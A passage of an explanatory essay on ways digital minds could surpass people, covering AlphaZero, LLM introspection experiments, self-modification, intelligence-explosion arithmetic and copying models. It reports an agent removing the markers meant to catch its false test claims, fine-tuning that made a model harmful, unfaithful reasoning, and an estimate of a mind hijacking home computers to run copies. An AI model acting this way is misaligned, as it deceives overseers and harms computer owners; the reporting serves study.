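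A probe can mislead because it might be computing the positions itself from a record of the text. So Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the robot's instructions and trained a new probe on the same internal activity. The new probe did worse, which suggests that the model had represented what the original instructions did.

Larger models trained on ordinary code still depend heavily on its appearance. In 2023 Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave models Python programs that began by swapping the names of two standard functions. A programmer who read that line would adjust, but the models mostly treated the names as if they still had their usual meanings. In some cases, larger models were more confident in the wrong answer than smaller ones.

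The closest test to Yudkowsky's Fibonacci example is EquiBench, which Anjiang Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. Models must decide whether two programs give the same output for every input. In the two hardest categories, the best scores were 63.8 and 76.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' answers often depended on how similar the programs looked. Newer models may do better, and a model that can run both programs can catch many differences, although trying a few inputs doesn't prove that their outputs always match.

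Training can therefore produce some perception of what code does without anyone designing it, but the models in these tests lacked the reliable sense that Yudkowsky described. Their skill at writing programs is not good evidence of that sense, because much programming can be done with familiar patterns.

### Turning calculation into intuition

People can reason about what they see, but they can't change how they see it by deciding to. They also can't reassign their visual cortex to arithmetic while doing accounts. Yudkowsky thought designed minds could mix deliberate and automatic thought much more freely. He illustrated this with a Kasparov who could write search programs into his own perception of the board. A designed mind might also use careful reasoning in a process that is automatic in people, such as forming a concept. A child learns what a dog is without choosing how the brain stores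 the category. A designed mind could inspect the examples, see that it had drawn the category's boundary in the wrong place, and rebuild the concept.

Game-playing programs already do part of this. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It has a neural network that judges a position in one step, much like a player's first impression, and a search that tries sequences of moves. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will choose, which turns the results of calculation into intuition. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

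Search still adds a great deal. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 in Go with search and 3,055 for the network alone, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each loss. But training can turn a surprising amount of calculation into intuition. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate the judgements of the chess program Stockfish, which searches deeply. Their network did no search during play but still reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.

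Human players also turn calculation into habit over years of practice, but they can't attach an exact search routine to their perception. AlphaZero's engineers attached one for it, but AlphaZero can't write a different routine for a position that needs one. It therefore has only some of the freedom that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero trained without human games, yet McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts can be read out of its network. Much of what people have learned about chess is apparently useful to any strong player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

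They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Their method had several stages.

- They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned last.
- For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in the chosen and rejected lines. They also made v depend on as few parts of the network as possible.
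- They then tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- Finally, they kept only concepts that could be described better in terms of patterns from AlphaZero's games than patterns from human games. That removed another 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

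Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn them. Each grandmaster worked on puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

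| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for two less valuable pieces a few moves later. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four after studying it.

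Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero was novel in how it combined such ideas and when it used them. They suggest that people learn strong expectations about which principles apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero puts less weight on keeping valuable pieces. If so, the new knowledge the study found was mostly a new use of familiar ideas, which is weaker evidence for an alien way of thinking than the phrase "machine-unique knowledge" suggests.

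The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is also limited. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but treating each concept as one observation gives at least 0.3, given these results. Even so, the gain is probably not due to chance alone. But no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

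### Quality superintelligence and universal explainers

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass people. It could do the same thinking faster, consist of many smaller minds working together, or think better. He calls the last kind a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in how it thinks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to his book, explains that such a mind could do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. It needn't be better at the tasks people can already do, so the idea doesn't depend on the single scale of intelligence that Kelly rejects.

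Bostrom supports the idea by comparing people with other animals, which can't do much of what people can, however much time they have. He also points to people who lack one particular ability that most others have. People with face blindness, for example, may see perfectly well but fail to recognise a friend's face, and have to rely on the friend's voice, hair or way of walking. On this view, everyone may have a similar deficit for computer code or economics without knowing it.

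The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with paper and computers. If it is something else, he says, Rees must believe that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as little different from believing in the supernatural.

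The second half of that reply assumes what it needs to prove. Rees could believe that everything has an explanation and that only other minds can understand some of those explanations. The parallel with general-purpose computers supports Deutsch better. If other minds work by computation, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the steps of any of them. But following the steps of a thought is different from understanding it. Someone could do a translation program's arithmetic by hand for years without learning a word of either language.

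*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about the dangers of AI, argues that people understand complicated systems by grouping their parts into new wholes, as when many individual traders become a market. Each whole has simpler rules of its own, so it fits into a small working memory. The essay concludes that human thought is "universally capable" and that limits on memory and processing are only a matter of quantity. This argument depends on every system having a simple enough description at some level. The essay takes the universe to be generally like this, which is plausible for much of science but hard to establish for everything. It still predicts that AI will overtake humanity.

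### Three million years of arithmetic

We can estimate how long it would take a person to make up for a difference in speed by hand. Sotala cites Bostrom's 1997 estimate that running a mind takes 10^14 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 3.2 million years to carry out one second of that mind's operations.

- One second of the other mind's thinking would take 10^14 seconds to work through.
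- A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this is 10^14 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7), or about 3.2 million years.

An 80-year life allows about 2.5 billion operations, so the work would take some 40,000 lifetimes. The starting figure is very uncertain. Sotala also cites an estimate of 10^11 operations a second, which would reduce the time to about 3,200 years, still far longer than anyone lives. The range Sotala cites for detailed copies of human brains begins at 10^18, which would raise the time to 32 billion years.

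Deutsch would say that people should use a computer, and a modern AI chip can do 10^14 simple operations in about a tenth of a second. That saves time, but the person may not understand the result any better. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof filled 200 terabytes, which would take about 250,000 years to read at an ordinary pace. Mathematicians understand the question and the method, and programs can check the proof. But there are too many cases for a person to go through, and nobody has found a short explanation of why the limit is 7,824.

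### Where the disagreement is real

Bostrom and Deutsch disagree largely because they mean different things by "can't". Bostrom is talking about what people can't do in practice, and Deutsch about what they couldn't do with any amount of time and memory. A task that takes three million years by hand is impossible only in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom also allows for something like Deutsch's view by distinguishing the tasks a mind can do itself, its "direct reach", from those it can do by first building something better, its "indirect reach". He thinks the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. If people can build them too, people have the same indirect reach.

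Bostrom and Deutsch disagree about whether anything like the step from apes to humans could happen again. Bostrom uses that step as a model for how far a better mind might exceed ours. Deutsch thinks the step consisted of gaining the ability to create explanations, and that there is no further step of the same kind. If a person were given unlimited time and a vastly larger memory but no new modules, Deutsch would expect them to be able to understand anything another mind could explain. Someone who takes Bostrom's comparison with animals literally would expect some explanations to remain out of reach.

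No experiment can yet test this, and chess is a poor test case because it is a finite game. A player with unlimited time and paper could work out the best move in every position, so no chess idea could be beyond people in principle. The AlphaZero study gives Deutsch some support, because people needed only a few examples to learn ideas from a machine that had never learned from people. But the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn, so they would have missed any that can't be taught. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar or useful in only one position, and nobody knows whether any were too difficult for a grandmaster.

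The same study supports Bostrom's practical claim more directly. Four of the best players in the world missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves before studying its ideas, and still missed about half afterwards. Understanding an idea is often much easier than finding it, so a mind that finds good ideas first can have a large advantage even if it could explain all of them.

Go provides evidence on a larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that professionals played better after AlphaGo appeared in 2016. They also made more new moves, and their new moves were better than before. The players had learned from the machines, but the best programs remained far stronger than any of them.

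## Understanding and changing one's own workings

Go players improved by studying the machines' moves, but they couldn't look inside their own brains to see why they had been choosing worse ones. Yudkowsky expected designed minds to have much better access to themselves. People can think about their thoughts, he wrote, but not about individual neurons, and most of what lies in between is also hidden from them. Nobody can watch their own brain

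- form a concept and store it,
- divide attention between competing demands,
- move from one thought to the next,
- lay down a memory, or
- strengthen a skill through practice.

People can influence processes such as memory storage only indirectly. Someone who wants to remember a phone number can repeat it, but can't check whether the brain has stored it correctly. A mind that could observe and adjust such processes might repair its own faults, and some repairs might make it better at finding other faults.

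### How well people know their own reasons

People can nearly always give a reason for what they did, so they rarely notice that they can't observe the mental process behind it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to this process and instead draw their reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. These reasons are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

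In the paper's best-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite this experiment against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that one pair seemed smoother without knowing why. The position effect also appears only in many people's combined choices, so no single shopper could have observed it.

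Another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe avoids this problem by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked people to write essays against their own opinions, and the writers' opinions moved towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week before, the writers said they had always held their new opinion. Psychologists disagree about why writing such essays changes people's opinions, but these writers had not noticed the change.

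Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. Their own experiments came close to doing so. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

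### Detecting a planted thought

Language models can also explain themselves fluently, but their explanations are no more reliable than people's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment much like the one with the stockings. When the correct answer came first in every example a model saw, the model began to favour the first answer. In related tests, models used hints that researchers had planted in the question, but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

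A model learns from human writing how people talk about their thoughts, so its answers about its own thoughts are weak evidence of what is happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, that compare a model's answers with a known fact about its internal state.

- Lindsey asked a Claude model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text.
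- He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing bread.
- In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.
- In some trials he added the bread pattern to the model's activations, and in others he added nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word for it, and then identified it correctly. With injections at the best strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while very strong ones made the model talk nonsense. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't simply becoming more agreeable.

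Lindsey warns that the model may invent the rest of its account, such as how a thought feels. He counts a correct report as introspection only if it depends on the internal state, the model did not work it out by reading its own output, and the network represents the fact that it is having the thought. He has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that the models may detect only that something is unusual, which wouldn't require any knowledge of their own workings. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four models with publicly available weights often reported these as injections, even after being told the difference. The objection is a good one, although the researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

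*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works in Google's open-weight model Gemma 3. Some parts of the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other parts that would make the model answer "no". Before its chatbot training, Gemma answered "yes" about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was a thought to detect. In another model, the ability to tell whether a thought was present appeared once training began comparing better answers with worse ones.

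Chatbot training also seems to hide some of the ability. When researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Low success rates may therefore partly reflect a trained tendency to deny having thoughts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found components that influence whether a model reports an injection and which location it gives. These findings make it less likely that the reports are an artefact of wording, but the mechanism may still do no more than detect a disturbance.

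### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A hungry person can feel their hunger, while other people have to infer it from behaviour. Philosophers call this direct knowledge of one's own states privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains how researchers can test for it in a language model. A model's "temperature" setting controls how randomly it chooses words. A model can sometimes infer from a sentence it has just written whether its temperature was high or low, but a different model can infer this equally well from the same sentence, so the first model has no privileged access in this case.

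In other cases, a model does seem to have some privileged access to its own workings. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports such access in leading models, though a model that does well on one task may do badly on another. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

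Training may improve a model's self-knowledge even when that isn't the goal. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models were trained to make decisions that followed a hidden preference. With enough practice, some began to describe the preference accurately, although nobody had trained them to. These models used more similar internal processes for deciding and for reporting than the others did. If this holds outside a controlled setting, researchers could check a model's self-report without having to trust it.

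### The part of a model that can be put into words

As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out, people's brains control their posture and breathing without their noticing, but people can describe and change a deliberate plan. The technical paper it summarizes, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds a similar division in Claude.

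The researchers made small changes to the model's activations and calculated how each would affect its chance of saying a given word, now or later. Averaging the effect over a thousand texts gave them a pattern for every word in the model's vocabulary. They call the states made from a few of these patterns the J-space.

They then divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation, but it controlled most of what the model could report. For example, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and swapped its internal representation for that of another sport. The new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the inside parts, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside parts.

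Claude also used the J-space for some kinds of reasoning. When it read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Much of its knowledge of Spanish therefore worked without the J-space, the part it could report on.

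The connection between the J-space and speech is partly built into the method, because the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words. The experiments on reasoning are stronger evidence. The method can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, so the model may be able to report more than the J-space contains.

A digital mind needn't rely on introspection. Its developers can record every activation exactly, while a brain scanner measures the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. With permission and the right tools, a model could examine the same records. It would then be studying itself as a scientist would, and it might not understand the data even if they were complete.

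### Trying changes on copies

Editing a mind is safer if somebody can restore the original. A programmer can copy a digital mind, change the copy and compare it with the original, while a surgeon has no spare copy of a patient's brain on which to test an operation. Sotala imagines a mind testing thousands or millions of altered copies of itself, deleting those that got worse or stayed the same and keeping those that improved.

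According to Sotala, a mind that modifies itself must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. An AI could be easy to modify if its makers designed it that way, and it might even read its own design documents, but an upload would have the same tangled structure as the brain it came from. Random changes require less understanding, but most will fail, so the tests of those changes have to be very accurate.

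Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes are real improvements, and a test passes all 10 but also wrongly passes 1 per cent of the rest. About 110 changes will pass, of which only 10 are improvements. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave about 11, including all 10 improvements. Copies make it easy to repeat tests, but they don't help if every test misses the same fault, such as one that appears only after years of use.

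Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried a limited version of this in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. It edited copies of its own code, tested them on real programming problems and kept a collection of working versions to build on. After 80 rounds, its success rate on one set of problems had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Some ancestors of the best version performed worse than the versions they came from. Natural selection tends to eliminate such intermediate steps, but this program could keep them and modify them further.

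Better methods can improve performance as much as better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This was an unusually large gain on one well-defined problem, so it doesn't show that thinking in general can be improved as much.

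### Damaging one's own goals

A mind that can edit its motives can also do so badly. In what Sotala and others call wireheading, a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala's example is an upload that is distressed by its friends' deaths and makes itself believe they are still alive. Afterwards it may see no reason to undo the change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar on a small scale. In one experiment, Zhang's team wanted it to stop claiming that it had run tests when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the team used to detect false claims.

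Goals can also change by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, it gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Improving one skill could similarly change a mind's aims in ways that tests of that skill wouldn't reveal.

Sotala mentions two safeguards. A mind could prove mathematically that a change would preserve its goals, or it could test altered copies intensively before adopting the change. A proof would require an exact statement of the goals, which nobody has for a system like GPT-4o. Testing is more practical, and the unaltered original could judge the results because its motives would be intact. But a copy much cleverer than the original might be able to fool it.

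### Improving the improver

Human culture already improves itself. Writing made science easier, for example, and science led to computers. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement, because the knowledge grows while the brains that produce it stay almost the same. He put the evolution of human intelligence in the same category, because each adaptation made others possible but natural selection itself didn't improve.

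In strong self-improvement, the improvements also change the process that produces them. An AI that improved its own ability to design software could use that ability in its next attempt to improve itself. Yudkowsky knew of no example in nature, so he warned against assuming that the process would follow the exponential growth of human culture, since it could be slower at first and faster later.

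A program that improves itself doesn't necessarily get better at making improvements. An optimizing compiler makes code run faster, and it can do this to its own code. It then runs faster but makes the same improvements as before, so a second attempt achieves nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine went further, because it changed itself by programming and the changes made it better at programming. But it improved only the tools and instructions around its language model, which stayed fixed, much as people improve their notebooks and methods without changing their brains.

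Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do most of the work at first. An early AI might improve a few small parts of itself, but those improvements would rarely lead to others. The AI's contribution would become important only once it was fairly intelligent, so he did not regard self-improvement as a shortcut to building an intelligent machine.

### The ladder calculation

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the question is whether each rung gives a mind enough new ideas to reach the next one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the same question using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions caused by one neutron. For a mind, k is the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible.

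If the first gain has a size of 1, it leads to a second gain of k, a third of k² and so on. When k is below 1, these add up to a fixed total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5, the total is 2, so self-improvement only doubles the original gain. With k = 0.9, it is 10. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| k | Total after 10 further rounds | After 50 further rounds | Eventual total |
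|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 51 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | No limit |

Small differences in k matter most when k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. A rough estimate of k may therefore be of little use for predicting the outcome.

The calculation also leaves out how long a round takes. In the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was slow enough to control only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared after a delay. With the same k and no need for the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, with the same k, an AI that can improve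 its software immediately would improve faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

In practice, k would probably change as the easiest improvements ran out. Suppose it is 1.2 in the first round and falls by 0.1 in each later round. The gains grow at first, then shrink, and total about 8.4. A brief period of accelerating progress therefore doesn't show that the process will continue without limit.

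### The proportionality thesis and diminishing returns

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out Good's argument in steps. People will build human-level AI, then extend it beyond the most intelligent person. That AI will lead to one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers concludes that this will happen unless what he calls defeaters, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevent it.

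The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In the ladder calculation, this means k = 1. If an increase of 10 points always leads to another 10, intelligence can rise without limit. If each increase leads to one only half as large, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20.

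Faster thinking would also shorten each round of redesign. Chalmers imagines machines that need two years of their own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first round takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months. At that rate, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but thinks progress could still be rapid until it reached a physical limit.

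The main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which the return on mental work is the logarithm of that work, so doing ten times the work adds only a fixed amount to the return. A million units of work then give a return of 6. If a mind adds those 6 units to its original million, its next return is 6.000003, a result he calls an "intelligence fizzle".

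There is good evidence for diminishing returns in chip-making. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies hired more and more researchers, and an AI could similarly keep improving itself if each improvement provided enough extra research effort.

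Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each advance in human intelligence. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. The comparison also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers may find different steps easy or hard.

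Economists can express the disagreement more precisely. Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, and let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

- If r = 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The AI works twice as fast by then, so it needs twice as long.
- If r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, and the AI does it in the same time as before.
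- If r = 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research, and the AI needs only about 71 per cent of the time.

An r below 1 slows growth but doesn't end it, whereas a k below 1 sets a limit. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which includes all three cases. The model also assumes that research depends only on thinking. If researchers need to run large experiments, a shortage of chips could slow them down however clever they are.

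### Measured effects on AI research

We can't measure the effect of AI on research by asking researchers how much faster they have become. In 2025, METR studied 16 experienced software developers working on 246 of their own tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they gave a plausible account of something they couldn't directly observe. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

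Anthropic measures one relevant skill directly by giving its models a program that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run faster. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.5 made the program 16.5 times faster in November 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 made it 34 times faster in February 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. This is a large advantage on a task with a clear score, but research also involves deciding which models to train and what to test.

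The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go, just as the sequential part of a job limits the gain from extra processors. If coding takes up a third of a research team's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the team works only 1.5 times as fast. To double the team's speed, AI must halve the total time the research takes, including time spent waiting for experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with very large gains in coding.

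Google DeepMind has reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system it announced in 2025, sped up the training of the Gemini models it depends on. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent.

If Google used that saving to run more searches of the same kind, and they were equally productive, the next gain would be about a hundredth of the first, so k in the ladder calculation would be about 0.01. But this counts only the computing time saved. If faster training also produced a Gemini that was better at finding improvements, k would be higher. Strong self-improvement depends on this kind of feedback.

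## Copying, sharing and merging minds

When engineers improve a digital mind, they can pass the improvement to every other copy by sending a file, whereas people have to learn each skill for themselves. Bostrom and Sotala therefore expect groups of digital minds to have a large advantage over groups of people, even if no single copy thinks better than a person. The size of this advantage depends on how many copies the available hardware can run and how much they gain from working together.

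### Raising a person and copying a file

Human pregnancy takes nine months, and Sotala points out that a child usually needs another two or three decades before it can do productive work. He cites an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to age 18 in the United States. By contrast, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters fills a terabyte, so a 100-gigabit-per-second network connection can send a copy with all the original's knowledge in 80 seconds.

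In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add that a population of digital minds could change as fast as it grows. An owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware. A company would need years to replace its staff with better-trained people.

Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a mind could run by taking over other people's computers, as criminals do to send spam. In 2012, about 290,000 home computers were running a volunteer science project at a combined 10^15 operations a second, or about 3.4 billion each. If future computers were a hundred times faster, 350,000 of them (the largest criminal network he cites) could carry out about 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second, enough for about 12,000 copies of a mind that needed 10^13 operations a second. The estimate leaves out memory and the slow connections between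 homes, either of which could prevent a large model from running this way.

Copies could more realistically run on the hardware that trains the model. For a standard language model with N parameters, we can estimate how many copies that hardware could run as follows.

- Generating one token takes about 2N operations, because the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total.
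- Training on one token takes about 6N. The model spends 2N on a prediction and about 4N on working out how each parameter should change.
- Suppose training on 10^13 tokens took 100 days. In another 100 days, the same hardware could generate three times as many tokens (6N ÷ 2N), or 3 × 10^13.
- There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so this is about 3.5 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second each, that is enough for about 350,000 copies.

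The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. Ten tokens a second is about seven and a half words a second, nearly four times the speed of Zheng and Meister's advanced typist.

The actual number of copies is lower because the calculation assumes that chips are as efficient in generation as in training. They are usually less efficient in generation because they have to wait for data from memory. If they reach 40 per cent of their top speed in training but only 10 per cent in generation, the number of copies falls to about 87,000. Copies also have to read, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If each copy reads nine new tokens for every token it writes, the hardware can run fewer than 9,000 copies.

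That many copies would still be a large workforce with no training period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected much larger clusters of chips and wrote in 2024 that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. But adding copies can't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Averaging what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks sharing knowledge matters even more than the number of copies. The University of Toronto reported in 2023 that this was partly why he had begun to warn about AI.

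People have to put what they know into words, and each listener has to rebuild the knowledge from them. Copies of a model can instead exchange changes to their weights (parameters). In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes copies that each study different data and work out how their weights should change. All of them then adopt the average change. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, and one copy's data would raise it by 0.04 while the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. If the copies start each small step with the same weights, the result is the same as if a single model had studied all the data.

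Developers already train large models this way, with many groups of chips working on different examples and combining their changes after every step. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on eight groups of chips that exchanged changes only once every 500 steps, and it performed as well as a model trained in the usual way.

Hinton has given different estimates of how much information the copies exchange. In the interview, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. In a talk summarized by the website Stellar Moments, he gives a figure of a billion bits, compared with about 100 for a sentence. The copies would then exchange 10 million times as much information as a sentence contains, or 10 billion times as much using the figure from the interview.

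Both comparisons exaggerate how much the copies learn from each other. At about one bit per character, a million words of English contain roughly 6 million bits. A copy that studied them and then sent a trillion bits of changes would send over 160,000 times as much data as it had read, yet the changes couldn't contain more new information about the world than the text did. Sending the text would take far less bandwidth, but the receiving copy would then have to study it. Sending the changes avoids that work, which saves a lot of computation when thousands of copies have each studied something different.

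In another summary from Stellar Moments, Hinton compares the copies to a thousand students who each take a different university course and end up knowing all thousand. This works best if the students share what they learn throughout the course. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tested what happens when models share only at the end. They trained copies of an image-recognition model on eight different tasks, one task per copy, then added the changes together in one model. On average, the combined model was about 91 per cent as accurate as the copy trained for each task. When they combined only two copies at a time, the figure was about 99 per cent.

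The method also requires a common starting point. Two networks trained separately may learn the same things but store them in different places, so a unit that detects curves in one may detect straight edges in the other. Averaging the two units would produce one that does neither job well. In the passage AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program updating each other every hour, but adds that sharing memories directly requires a standard format. He doesn't expect the first digital copies of human brains to have one.

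### How little people can communicate

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, in *Living Together* (2017), measures this difference with what he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

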